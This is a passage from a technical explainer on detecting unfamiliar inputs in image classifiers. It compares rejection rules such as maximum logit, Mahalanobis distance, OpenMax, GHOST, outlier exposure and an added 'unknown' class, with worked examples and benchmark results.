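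Their analysis also suggests another reason for the distance's poor results in 2022. In one transformer, they changed only the length of unfamiliar images' feature vectors, not the direction. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector accepted all of these images when the length was halved and rejected all of them when it was doubled. If unfamiliar images had short feature vectors in Dietterich and Guyer's networks, that alone could have made the distance fail, even if it gave no weight to irrelevant features. The first prediction's success in 2022 is therefore now poor support for the hypothesis.

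The success of the rescaled distance shows that the direction of a feature vector can reveal an unfamiliar input even when its length does not. How much length helps seems to depend on the task. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that direction is often enough on CIFAR-10, but that length adds useful information on ImageNet.

### What the logits leave out

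Some evidence of novelty is present in the feature vector but doesn't affect the logits. Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-100 network had 384 features and ten known classes, each with its own weight vector. Ten weight vectors span at most ten dimensions, so a feature vector can move in at least 374 independent directions without changing any logit. An unfamiliar image could lie far from all the training images in one of these directions and still get an ordinary score.

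Rabinowitz and colleagues describe a milder version of this, which they call the attenuation hypothesis. Training a model to separate the known classes gives each class many weights close to zero, so features that matter only to other classes barely affect its logit. An unfamiliar object may activate those features in unusual ways, but the small weights nearly erase this evidence. For one ImageNet class in a large transformer, the average logit was 8.959 for real members and 8.143 for unfamiliar images that the model assigned to the class. Their own score, which also compares the features before weighting with the class average, was 0.647 for the real members and 0.369 for the unfamiliar images. They picked the unfamiliar images with the most confident predictions, so the logits were bound to be close, but these are also the images for which another test is most needed.

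This narrows the Familiarity Hypothesis, which may well explain why the largest logit works but does not show that the network's features contain no sign of novelty. Where that sign appears varies from model to model. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from separate directions of the feature space. In one transformer, most of the useful signal came from directions in which familiar images hardly vary. Other models needed only a few of the directions in which familiar images vary most.

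### Classes with no training examples

Recent theory offers another way to ask what place a network has for a missing class. It builds on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. If training continues long after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training images, three things happen:

- The feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point, the class average.
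- The class averages spread out around the centre until every pair is separated by the same angle, the widest angle possible for that number of classes.
- The weight vector of each class lines up with the class average.

With K classes, the cosine of the shared angle is −1/(K − 1). Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart, and ten are about 96° apart. Full collapse takes very long training, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the same tendencies appear earlier and in many kinds of network, so an ordinary classifier will often show partial collapse.

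It is unclear whether collapse makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites work by Haas and colleagues as showing that nearly collapsed features make detection harder, but Müller and Hein cite Haas and colleagues as suggesting that early collapse may help.

The pattern changes when some classes have far fewer examples than others. Beyond a certain imbalance, the weight vectors of the rare classes merge into one and the network can no longer tell those classes apart, an effect called minority collapse. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, studied the extreme case, in which some classes on the label list have no training examples. They proved that, as training approaches its optimum, the weight vectors of all the empty classes become identical and perpendicular to those of the known classes.

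Training pulls a class's weight vector towards the features of that class's images and pushes it away from the features of other classes. An empty class has no images, so its vector only gets pushed, and the push is exactly the same for every empty class. Their vectors therefore end up in the same place.

Experiments mostly agreed. Li, Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 50 of the 100 classes left empty. With a loss function that scores each class separately, the average cosine between the weight vectors of two empty classes was 1.000, meaning they had merged completely. With the usual softmax loss it was 0.763, a partial merge. A small transformer trained with the softmax loss reached 1.000 within 100 passes through the data. In all these runs, the empty classes ended up nearly at right angles to the known ones.

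These results describe the weights of the empty classes, not the features of images that belong to them. Adding "fox" to the cat–dog model's list without any photographs would create a weight vector for "fox", but the encoder would still turn a fox into features much like a dog's. If "sofa" were also added without photographs, it would have the same weight vector as "fox", so the model would have no basis for choosing between them. The theory also fixes the length of every feature vector at 1, so it can't be used to determine whether unfamiliar images should have shorter feature vectors.

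### Inspecting a model

Results differ so much between networks that the following checks are worth running on the model in use. They require access to its features and weights, some test images of known classes, and the images of missing classes used earlier to test which labels the model gives them.

1. **Save the features.** Record the feature vector and logits of every image, along with the weights of the last layer. Many networks compute each feature by averaging a map of activations over the whole picture. If yours does, save the peak and the spread of each map too. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, found that peaks separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of textures better than averages did. In one ImageNet transformer, peaks barely helped a detector based on nearest neighbours, but adding the spread cut the share of unfamiliar images it accepted from 69% to 37%.
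2. **Compare magnitudes within each label.** Compare the foxes labelled "dog" with real dogs, not with all known images together. Otherwise, ordinary differences between known classes can look like signs of novelty.
3. **Count the active features.** Use several thresholds, such as the values that 60%, 90% and 99% of activations on known images fall below. If features can be negative, count the contributions w_kj z_j by absolute size instead.
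4. **Blur or mask the object.** Keep the background, and note how far the logit of the predicted class falls. Then blur a patch of background of the same size for comparison. A mask that covers the outline is a stricter test than a blur that leaves it visible. List the features whose contributions changed most.

The combination of results suggests what is happening:

| Unfamiliar images, compared with known images given the same label | Likely explanation | What to try |
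|---|---|---|
| Fewer active features and a lower logit | Familiar features are missing | Reject images with a low largest logit |
| Similar features and logit; the logit falls when the object is blurred | The object shares features with the known class, as a fox does with a dog | Train on extra, similar classes, each with its own label |
| Similar logit, but an unusual feature vector | The weights hide the evidence | Use a score that compares whole feature vectors |
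| The logit falls only when something other than the object is blurred | The background or a second object produced the label | Locate the objects and score each one separately |

If foxes and dogs look alike on all of these measures, the difference may still lie in a combination of features that the checks did not examine, or the network may never have learned a feature that separates the two. Li and colleagues, who ran the keyboard and porcupine experiment, point out that in the second case no detector built on the network's features can remove the error.

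## Choosing a rule for rejecting inputs

A rejection rule gives each input a score, usually computed from its logits or its feature vector, and compares the score with a threshold. Any such rule divides the feature space into an accepted region and a rejected region. Under the earliest theory of open-set recognition, a rule is worse when more of its accepted region lies far from any training example.

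### Open space risk

In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the first formal definition of open set recognition and introduced open space risk, the ratio given earlier for closed-set classifiers. They defined it for one class at a time, as the share of the accepted region that lies far from that class's training examples. If a rule accepts a region with an area of 50, and 40 of that is far from the training examples, the risk is 0.8.

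Shrinking the accepted region lowers this risk, but the rule then rejects more real members of the class. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the rule f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where R_O is the open space risk, R_E is the ordinary error on the training data and λ sets how much that error matters. A user can also add a hard limit on one kind of error, such as the share of impostors that a face-verification system may accept.

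The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance, or in which space. It could be the space of pixels, feature vectors or logits, and the choice matters a great deal.

### From a half-space to a slab

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates one class from the others with a single flat boundary. If the class is "dog", the SVM accepts every input on the dogs' side of the boundary, even though almost all of that side is open space, far from any training example.

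The 1-vs-Set machine of Scheirer and colleagues adds a second boundary, parallel to the first, on the far side of the dogs. It accepts only inputs between the two boundaries. An ordinary SVM would classify a raccoon that lies beyond the dogs as a dog, but the 1-vs-Set machine can reject it.

To place the boundaries, the method starts with a slab just wide enough to hold the training examples of the class. If that width is δ and the current width is w, the slab's risk is

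w/δ + δ/w + p_A ω_A + p_Ω ω_Ω

The first term grows as the slab widens, and the second grows as it narrows. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when w = δ, and rises to 2.5 if the slab becomes twice or half as wide. The other two terms let the user put extra weight, p_A and p_Ω, on the spaces beside the two boundaries, ω_A and ω_Ω. The method then moves the boundaries step by step to reduce the sum of this risk and the training error.

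In one test with 88 classes, each classifier was trained on images of its own class and five others, then had to reject images from all 87 other classes. Over all classes, the 1-vs-Set machines beat ordinary linear SVMs by a statistically significant margin in all but one comparison.

The slab has a limited width but extends without limit parallel to its boundaries. In a large ball, its open space risk is close to 1 under Scheirer and colleagues' formula, which divides by the accepted region. They argue that the risk is zero because the slab's share of a ball approaches zero as the ball grows, but that reasoning divides by the whole ball. Suppose a slab is one unit wide in two dimensions, with training examples along ten units of its length. Within a circle of radius 1,000, the slab has an area of about 2,000, which is only 0.06% of the circle, but about 99.5% of the slab is far from the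 training examples. Geng and colleagues also conclude that the slab leaves the problem unsolved.

### Probabilities that fade with distance

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014) fixed this with compact abating probability, a probability of class membership that falls as an input moves away from the training data. "Compact" means that the region accepted at a given threshold is bounded in every direction. For example, if the probability is exp(−d²), where d is the distance to the nearest training example, a threshold of 0.1 accepts inputs up to 1.52 units away, and a threshold of 0.01 accepts inputs up to 2.15 units away.

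The same work uses this idea in a classifier called the Weibull-calibrated SVM, named after the Weibull distribution, a standard statistical model of extreme values. For each class, an SVM trained on that class alone estimates the probability that the input belongs to it, and the classifier rules the class out if this probability is below 0.001. For each remaining class, a second SVM estimates the probability that the input fits the class and the probability that it does not fit the others. The classifier multiplies these two probabilities, picks the class with the largest product, and rejects the input if that product is below a threshold.

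The recommended final threshold is half the openness of the task, which is about 0.07 for the digit test described earlier and 0.36 for the stream insects. Geng and colleagues object that users rarely know the openness, since it depends on how many unknown classes will appear. They also doubt that one threshold suits every class.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, generalised the guarantee to rules that add up several such fading probabilities. They proved that these rules can reach zero open space risk if the threshold is strict enough, but warned that a rule this strict may recognise hardly anything beyond its training examples.

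Applying softmax afterwards can remove the guarantee. Suppose a classifier scores each class by the negative squared distance from the input to the class average, then converts the scores to probabilities with softmax. An input 100 units from one class average and 104 from the other gets a probability of almost 1 for the nearer class, although it is far from both.

Even when a guarantee holds, it applies only to the space in which the rule measures distance. A rule that accepts only a tiny region of feature space around the dogs can still accept a fox if the encoder gives foxes nearly the same features as dogs. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) surveyed a decade of methods with proven bounds on open space risk and judged them insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks.

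### Three scores for a trained network

Most networks in use have no such guarantee, but anyone with access to their internals can add a rejection rule without retraining. Three common rules use these scores:

- **Maximum softmax probability:** max_k p_k. Reject the input if the probability of its most likely class is low.
- **Maximum logit:** max_k w_k · z. Reject the input if its largest raw score is low.
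- **Mahalanobis distance:** min_k √((z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)). Reject the input if this distance is large.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the average feature vector μ_k of each class in the training data and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ makes a deviation from a class average count for less in directions where known images vary a lot. If Σ is the identity matrix, the result is the straight-line distance to the nearest class average.

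A model with two features shows how the scores differ. Class A has mean (4, 0), class B has mean (0, 4), and the covariance is the identity matrix. The logit weights are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so each logit equals one of the features. The system rejects any input whose largest logit is below 2.

| Input | Features | Softmax probability | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance | Decision at a logit of 2 |
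|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical A | (4, 0) | 0.98 | 4 | 0 | Accept, correctly |
| Novel object | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 1 | 3.16 | Reject, correctly |
| Half-hidden A | (1.5, 0) | 0.82 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Reject, wrongly |
| Novel object with A's features | (5, 1) | 0.98 | 5 | 1.41 | Accept, wrongly |

If the threshold were lowered to 1.2, the rule would accept the half-hidden A and still reject the novel object at (1, 1). But it would also still accept the novel object at (5, 1), which has a higher logit than a typical A. Switching to another score doesn't help, because the object at (5, 1) scores as more familiar than the half-hidden A on all three, so no threshold can reject that object and accept the half-hidden A.

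The rules also accept regions of very different shapes. The logit rule accepts every point with either feature at 2 or more, including (1000, 0). A softmax threshold of 0.9 accepts every point whose two features differ by at least 2.2. Both regions are unbounded. A limit on the Mahalanobis distance accepts only points inside two circles around the class averages, so its region is bounded, but a circle large enough to include the half-hidden A also includes (5, 1).

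In this example, direction alone would separate all four inputs correctly. The half-hidden A has the same direction as a typical A, while (5, 1) is about 11° off. This helps explain why rescaling feature vectors to the same length improved the Mahalanobis distance in the tests on 44 models described earlier. But real members of a class also vary in direction, so a limit tight enough to reject (5, 1) might reject many of them. The rule would also still accept a novel object at (5, 0).

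### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduces OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that adds an "unknown" output without retraining the network. OpenMax represents each input by its list of logits, v, because logits also reflect which other classes an image resembles. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for other sharks and for whales.

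The preparation uses only training images that the network classified correctly:

1. For each class j, average the logit vectors of its images. This average, μ_j, is the mean activation vector.
2. Measure the distance from each image's vector to μ_j and keep the largest distances, since these show how far a real member can stray. Bendale and Boult kept 20 per class.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to those distances. Its fitted shift τ_j, scale λ_j and shape κ_j give the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for the class: F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j), or 0 if d is less than τ_j.

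For a new input, OpenMax then adjusts the logits:

1. Rank the classes by logit and select the top α. The class at rank i gets the weight ω_j = 1 − ((α − i)/α) F_j(d_j), where d_j is the input's distance from μ_j. All other classes get a weight of 1.
2. Multiply each logit by its weight: v̂_j = v_j ω_j.
3. Give the amount removed to the unknown class: v̂_0 = Σ_j v_j (1 − ω_j).
4. Apply softmax to all the adjusted logits, including v̂_0. Reject the input if "unknown" is the most probable class, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

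The algorithm printed in the original paper has only the exponential where F_j belongs. Implemented as printed, it would penalise inputs close to the class average and not distant ones, which contradicts the paper's explanation.

Suppose an image has logits (6, 2, 1), so softmax gives the top class a probability of 98%. With α = 3, let the outlier probabilities be 0.9 for the top class and 0.6 for the second. Their weights are 1 − (2/3) × 0.9 = 0.4 and 1 − (1/3) × 0.6 = 0.8, and the third class keeps its full logit. The adjusted logits are 2.4, 1.6 and 1, and the unknown class gets the amounts removed from the first two, 3.6 + 0.4 = 4. Softmax then gives "unknown" 74% and the original top class 15%, so the system rejects the image.

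When an unfamiliar image produces small logits, the method can transfer little from them to the unknown class, so Bendale and Boult also keep a threshold and reject any input whose highest probability falls below it.

A test of OpenMax on AlexNet used 50,000 images of the network's thousand known classes, 15,000 images of 360 other classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, or 4.3% of the total. Its F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-Set machine applied to the same network's outputs.

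Half of the unfamiliar images in this test were fooling images, which OpenMax was especially good at rejecting. When a search finds an image with a high "baseball" score, the image's scores for related classes are usually far from the average pattern for baseball images. But these images were made to fool softmax, not OpenMax. Geng and colleagues cite later work by Rozsa and colleagues in which attacks aimed at the network's internal representation fooled softmax and OpenMax equally well.

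Geng and colleagues also point out that there is no principled way to choose how many of the largest distances to fit. When van den Bergh and colleagues tuned OpenMax for ordinary networks, the best number was 750 on two ImageNet tests and 100 on a third. The much simpler maximum logit still matched or beat the tuned OpenMax on all five of their tests with those networks.

### Training with known unknowns

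Builders who can retrain the network and have examples of inputs it should reject can use those examples to shape the feature space in three main ways.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, trains the network to be undecided about known unknowns. It keeps the usual loss for images of the K known classes and adds a penalty for each known unknown:

−λ (1/K) Σ_k log p_k

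For image models, λ is usually 0.5. The penalty is smallest when all classes get the same probability. For the aeroplane that the toy cat–dog model labelled a cat with 98% confidence, the penalty is 1.97 before multiplying by λ. It would be 0.69 if the model gave each animal 50%. A network can most easily even out the probabilities by shortening the feature vector, which brings all the logits towards zero. An earlier loss by Dhamija and colleagues differs only in its weighting.

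Objectosphere, also by Dhamija and colleagues, adds a direct penalty on feature magnitude:

- for an image of a known class: λ max(0, ξ − ‖z‖²)
- for a known unknown: λ ‖z‖²

Known images therefore receive a penalty if their squared magnitude is below ξ, and known unknowns receive one if their magnitude is above zero. With ξ = 10 and λ = 1, the typical A in the two-feature example has no penalty because its squared magnitude is 16, while the half-hidden A has a penalty of 7.75. The novel object at (1, 1) would have a penalty of 2 if it were a known unknown.

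The simplest method is to add one more class, "none of these", and train it on the known unknowns with the ordinary loss. Van den Bergh and colleagues score an input using only the probabilities of the known classes, because a high probability for "none of these" already lowers the others. The model may not assign unknowns to the added class if they look unlike its training examples, as the keyboard and porcupine experiment showed.

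### Five ways to train and five ways to score

Van den Bergh and colleagues (2026) tested how these choices interact. They trained networks with outlier exposure, Objectosphere and an added class, and with two methods that use no known unknowns: ordinary training on the known classes, and ARPL. For each class, ARPL learns a point that represents everything outside the class, and pushes the class's features away from that point.

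They combined each network with the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit, OpenMax and two newer scores:

- **PostMax** divides each logit by ‖z‖ + 1, then uses the largest result to estimate the probability that the input is known.
- **GHOST** divides the largest logit by Σ_d |z_d − μ_d|/σ_d, where μ_d and σ_d are the average and standard deviation of feature d in the predicted class. An input loses score for every feature that is unusual for its class.

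Neither PostMax nor GHOST would fix the two-feature example. If every standard deviation is 1, PostMax's division gives the novel object at (5, 1) a score of 0.82 and GHOST gives it 2.5, both higher than the 0.6 that each method gives the half-hidden A.

The small tests used four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. An equal number of other CIFAR-100 classes served as known unknowns. The large tests used three divisions of ImageNet, P1 to P3, in which the known unknowns and unknown classes become increasingly similar to the known classes. The researchers trained every network from scratch to rule out earlier training on the unknown classes.

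The next table gives a combined score, in percent and averaged over all thresholds, that rewards both naming known images correctly and rejecting unknown ones. The first four columns of results use the maximum softmax probability.

| Training method | CIFAR, 50 unknown classes | P1 | P2 | P3 | P2 with PostMax | P3 with PostMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 90.4 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 78.1 | 68.8 | 78.9 |
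| ARPL | 90.6 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 78.4 | 69.8 | 79.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.2 | 77.4 | 66.9 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 77.0 |
| Objectosphere | 96.2 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 68.4 | 76.9 |
| Added class | 96.3 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 71.8 | 79.7 |

On CIFAR, all three methods that use known unknowns gain almost 6 points over ordinary training and perform about equally well. On P3 with softmax, the gain disappears. On P3 with PostMax, outlier exposure and Objectosphere fall about 2 points below ordinary training, while the added class does better than ordinary training. Someone who ran only the CIFAR test would have no reason to prefer the added class.

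Without known unknowns, the training method and the score affect results almost independently. On P2, switching from softmax to GHOST adds 4.2 points for ordinary training and 4.0 for ARPL. A team that can't retrain its model can therefore choose a score without worrying much about which of these two methods trained it.

### Magnitude collapse

Van den Bergh and colleagues trace the failures to how outlier exposure and Objectosphere use feature magnitude. Both methods shorten the feature vectors of known unknowns. If a cat–dog model has foxes among its known unknowns, the encoder can't easily shorten the vectors of foxes without also shortening those of similar-looking dogs. The dogs' vectors move towards the centre of the feature space, where they overlap with those of unknown images and other known classes. This effect is called magnitude collapse. No score computed afterwards can separate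 images whose features have merged.

The loss of accuracy falls mainly on a few classes. On P3, overall accuracy on known images fell from 85.7% with ordinary training to 84.6% with outlier exposure and 84.9% with Objectosphere. But in the networks trained with outlier exposure or Objectosphere, classes with shorter average feature vectors had clearly lower rates of correct recognition. Average vector length explained up to 38% of the differences in these rates between classes on P3, but usually under 10% on P1, where the known unknowns were easy to tell apart from the known classes.

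CIFAR and ImageNet differ in many ways besides similarity, including image size, number of classes and type of network, but a further experiment suggests that similarity matters more than scale. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, with the letters a to m as known unknowns. The digit 1 looks much like the letters i and l. With outlier exposure and Objectosphere, the networks accepted and correctly named 58.1% to 88.7% of the 1s, depending on the score, but at least 96.7% of the digits other than 1 and 9. Magnitude collapse can therefore occur in a small test if the known unknowns resemble a known class.

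The added class reduces the problem because the network must now be confident about every training image, including the known unknowns. With C outputs in total, a sufficient condition for a probability above 1 − ε is that the largest logit exceeds the next one by

log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(C − 1)

For a model with the outputs "cat", "dog" and "neither" and a target probability of 95%, the gap is 2.944 + 0.693 ≈ 3.64. Each logit is proportional to the length of the feature vector, so a very short vector can't produce this gap. If the three weight vectors have length 1 and are 120° apart, a feature vector that lines up with one of them produces a gap of 1.5 times its length, so it needs a length of about 2.4. Training can move the foxes in a third direction, away from the dogs, without pulling either group to the centre.

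The protection is incomplete. In the digit experiment, the network with an added class correctly accepted and named between 67.0% and 94.8% of the 1s, compared with 94.1% to 97.6% under ordinary training. A builder who adds a class for unknowns that resemble known classes should check the accuracy of each of those known classes.

The choice of score also matters more with an added class. A working system needs a single threshold, so van den Bergh and colleagues also chose one on validation data and measured accuracy on the test images, known and unknown together:

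| Training and score | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only, softmax | 83.7% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Known classes only, GHOST | 87.5% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| ARPL, GHOST | 87.7% | 80.5% | 78.6% |
| Outlier exposure, softmax | 84.3% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Added class, softmax | 79.0% | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| Added class, PostMax | 86.9% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Added class, GHOST | 89.0% | 79.0% | 78.5% |

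With plain softmax, training with the added class scores lower than ordinary training on all three ImageNet tests, by as much as 11 points, possibly because the network classifies the known unknowns it was trained on so confidently that a threshold chosen using them is too lenient for new unknowns. Using GHOST or PostMax instead recovers most of the lost points.

These figures also weaken the case for collecting known unknowns at all. At a fixed threshold, an ordinary network with GHOST is within 1.5 points of the best added-class result on P1 and within 0.7 points on P3, and it beats the added class on P2. The added class leads more clearly in the score averaged over all thresholds, where its best combination beats the best ordinary network by 1.1 points on P1, 3.1 on P2 and 0.8 on P3. The smaller differences may be chance, since the ImageNet results include no measure of variation between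 training runs.

The researchers repeated P2 with a transformer and found a similar pattern. They did not test networks pretrained on larger collections.

### Matching the rule to the situation

None of these rules is best everywhere, and which ones a team can use depends on its access to the model and the training data. The choices below are starting points to compare on the system's own images.

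| Situation | Rule to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Only the output probabilities are available | Maximum softmax probability | It discards how strongly the input matched any class |
| Logits are available, but not features or training data | Maximum logit | It rejects known objects that are blurred or half hidden |
| Features and training data are available, but retraining is not possible | GHOST, PostMax, or Mahalanobis distance on vectors rescaled to length 1 | The ranking varies between models |
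| People may submit images made to fool softmax | OpenMax, compared with a distance-based score | Attackers can also target the features |
| Known unknowns look unlike the known classes | Added class, outlier exposure or Objectosphere | Unknown classes in use may be more similar to the known ones |
| Known unknowns closely resemble some known classes | Added class, scored with GHOST or PostMax | Accuracy may fall on the similar known classes |
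| Unfamiliar inputs get the same features as a known class | No score will separate them; retrain with similar classes, each under its own label | The new features may not cover other unknown classes |

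## Checking whether the model's features can reveal the new class at all

If the encoder gives foxes and dogs the same features, no score can separate them, so it makes sense to check whether the features differ before choosing a rejection rule.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue more broadly that detectors based on an ordinary classifier measure the wrong thing. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. Logit-based scores measure how unsure the model is about which known label to give. But the user wants to know whether the input belongs to an unknown class, and an input from an unknown class can have features close to those of the training examples and get a confident label.

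This can happen because training favours features that separate the known classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* shows this with a linear encoder, z = Ax. Suppose the labels depend only on the input's component along one direction, a. The trained encoder then barely responds to other directions. If an unknown input differs from a known one by a vector δ at right angles to a, their feature vectors differ by Aδ, which is close to zero, so any score computed from the features has almost no difference to detect.

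Li and colleagues produced a similar failure with photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs, which training had not required it to distinguish from cats. On a two-dimensional map, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

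A low AUROC, however, could mean either that the features don't contain the difference or that they contain it in a form the Mahalanobis distance misses. A two-dimensional map can't show which is true, because it leaves out most of the feature space.

### The oracle test

To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell known images from unknown ones by their feature vectors. They trained it on labelled examples of both and measured its AUROC on images it had not seen. A real detector has no examples of the unknown class to learn from, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best that any feature-based score could do. They call the shortfall, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible error.

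The test covered four ImageNet networks and three collections of unknown images. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate known images from unknown ones.

The oracle only estimates the ceiling, since a curved boundary might separate the groups better than a flat one. The difference seems small. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared a linear separator with a small neural network on the same features. Switching to the network raised the AUROC from 0.989 to 0.991 on ImageNet and lowered it from 0.945 to 0.942 on CIFAR-100.

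Ordinary detectors often fall well short of the oracle because they have no information about which features matter. Suppose known images have 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an unknown class raises one of them by 3. A separator trained on both groups can use that feature alone to reach an AUROC of 0.98. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations of all 100 features, so chance variation in the other 99 hides most of the shift, and the AUROC is only about 0.67. Measuring the distance on just the useful feature would raise the AUROC to 0.97.

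Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves a general version of this for a detector that fits one bell-shaped distribution to the known data. If an unknown class shifts the average features by Δ without changing their covariance Σ, the detector's AUROC depends only on the size of the shift relative to normal variation, ‖Σ^(−1/2) Δ‖, and not on its direction, which is what the oracle uses.

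Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant features hurt detection in real networks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the features of known and unknown inputs together. They then kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and in the two transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the choice did not transfer between collections of unknown images. In the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that helped to detect one collection made detection worse on the other two.

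### Label uncertainty and novelty

Logit-based scores have the same limit, because the network computes its logits from the features. They also don't distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class is correct, from novelty, which means that no known class is correct.

Label uncertainty and novelty can each occur without the other. Photographs with several valid labels have high label uncertainty but no novelty, which is why the models' uncertainty separated them so poorly from unknown classes. Conversely, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Similarly, four logit-based scores from ImageNet models could barely distinguish close-up photographs of striped surfaces from ImageNet images.

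Li and colleagues also tested 14 image models on three collections of unknown images, setting each threshold to accept 95% of known images. On average, 66.5% of the unknown images also passed with the maximum softmax probability, and more than 60% passed with the other three logit-based scores. The rates varied widely. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes that resemble ImageNet's, 83% of unknown images passed the softmax threshold with a ResNet-18, compared with 56% with the largest model, a DINOv2 transformer.

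Error rates were high for text as well. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset and 83–88% from QNLI. The SNLI result is weak evidence about missing categories, since SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data and differs mainly in where its sentences come from.

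### Combined scores, outliers and an extra class

If feature-based and logit-based scores fail on different images, combining them should help. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis distance to the softmax score and also tried ViM, an established hybrid. On textures, the sum beat both of its parts for some models, but it had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. A newer hybrid, *CORE* (2026), separately scores the part of the feature vector that affects the logits and the part that does not. It had the highest average AUROC of the methods compared, 84.9%, and came first in three of five settings. These gains come from making better use of the features, so they are limited by the information the features contain.

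Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on known unknowns, changes the features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using other everyday photographs as known unknowns. Outlier exposure improved detection on most test collections but not on handwritten digits, which look little like the photographs. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, and by more than 10% on altered pictures of known classes, such as noisy or blurred ones. Training a network to have low confidence on unfamiliar images may also lower its confidence on unfamiliar pictures of a known class, such as dogs.

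Accuracy on ordinary images of known classes does not always fall. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compared six detection methods on photographs of plant diseases, and accuracy on the known classes remained stable with all of them. This result does not show how the methods handle known diseases photographed in unusual conditions.

Li and colleagues consider an added "anything else" class the most natural fix because it gives the model a correct answer for unknown inputs, but only if the class's training examples resemble the unknown inputs that appear later. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) reports that adding such a "garbage" class gave erratic results on video, possibly because the model had memorised the backgrounds of its training examples instead of learning what makes an action unfamiliar.

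### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Another approach is to train several networks and look for disagreement. A Bayesian network does much the same by keeping a distribution over possible weights instead of one fixed set. Both make it possible to divide a model's uncertainty in two:

H(average prediction) = average H(each prediction) + I

Here H is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. The first term on the right, called aleatoric uncertainty, represents ambiguity in the input itself. The remainder, I, called epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the networks disagree. *probly* (2026), a software library for such methods, explains the use of epistemic uncertainty to find unknown inputs by treating data from a source the model has never seen as the standard case of ignorance.

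With two cat–dog networks, the division works like this:

| Input | Probability of "cat" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog on one sofa | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Aeroplane | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Fox | 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

Epistemic uncertainty separates the aeroplane from the ambiguous photograph, which total uncertainty can't do. Epistemic uncertainty misses the fox because both networks learned to rely on the same features and classify it as a dog. It still measures disagreement about which known label is right.

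Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model sees more examples of its known classes, because fewer sets of weights remain plausible. With unlimited data it would vanish, even though unknown classes would still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian final layer that sorted images into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. More training data made the layer worse at detecting images from unknown classes, until it performed about as badly as an ordinary layer.

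The experiment varied only the last layer, so it is weaker evidence about ensembles of whole networks, which can fit the same data with different features and still disagree about unknown inputs. Raina and Schmah (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* that Bayesian scores beat their ordinary counterparts when the training set had 5,000 examples or fewer. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that adding networks to an ensemble improved detection. A team with little training data has good reason to try an ensemble, but it should check separately for classes on which all the networks agree.

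### Larger pretrained models

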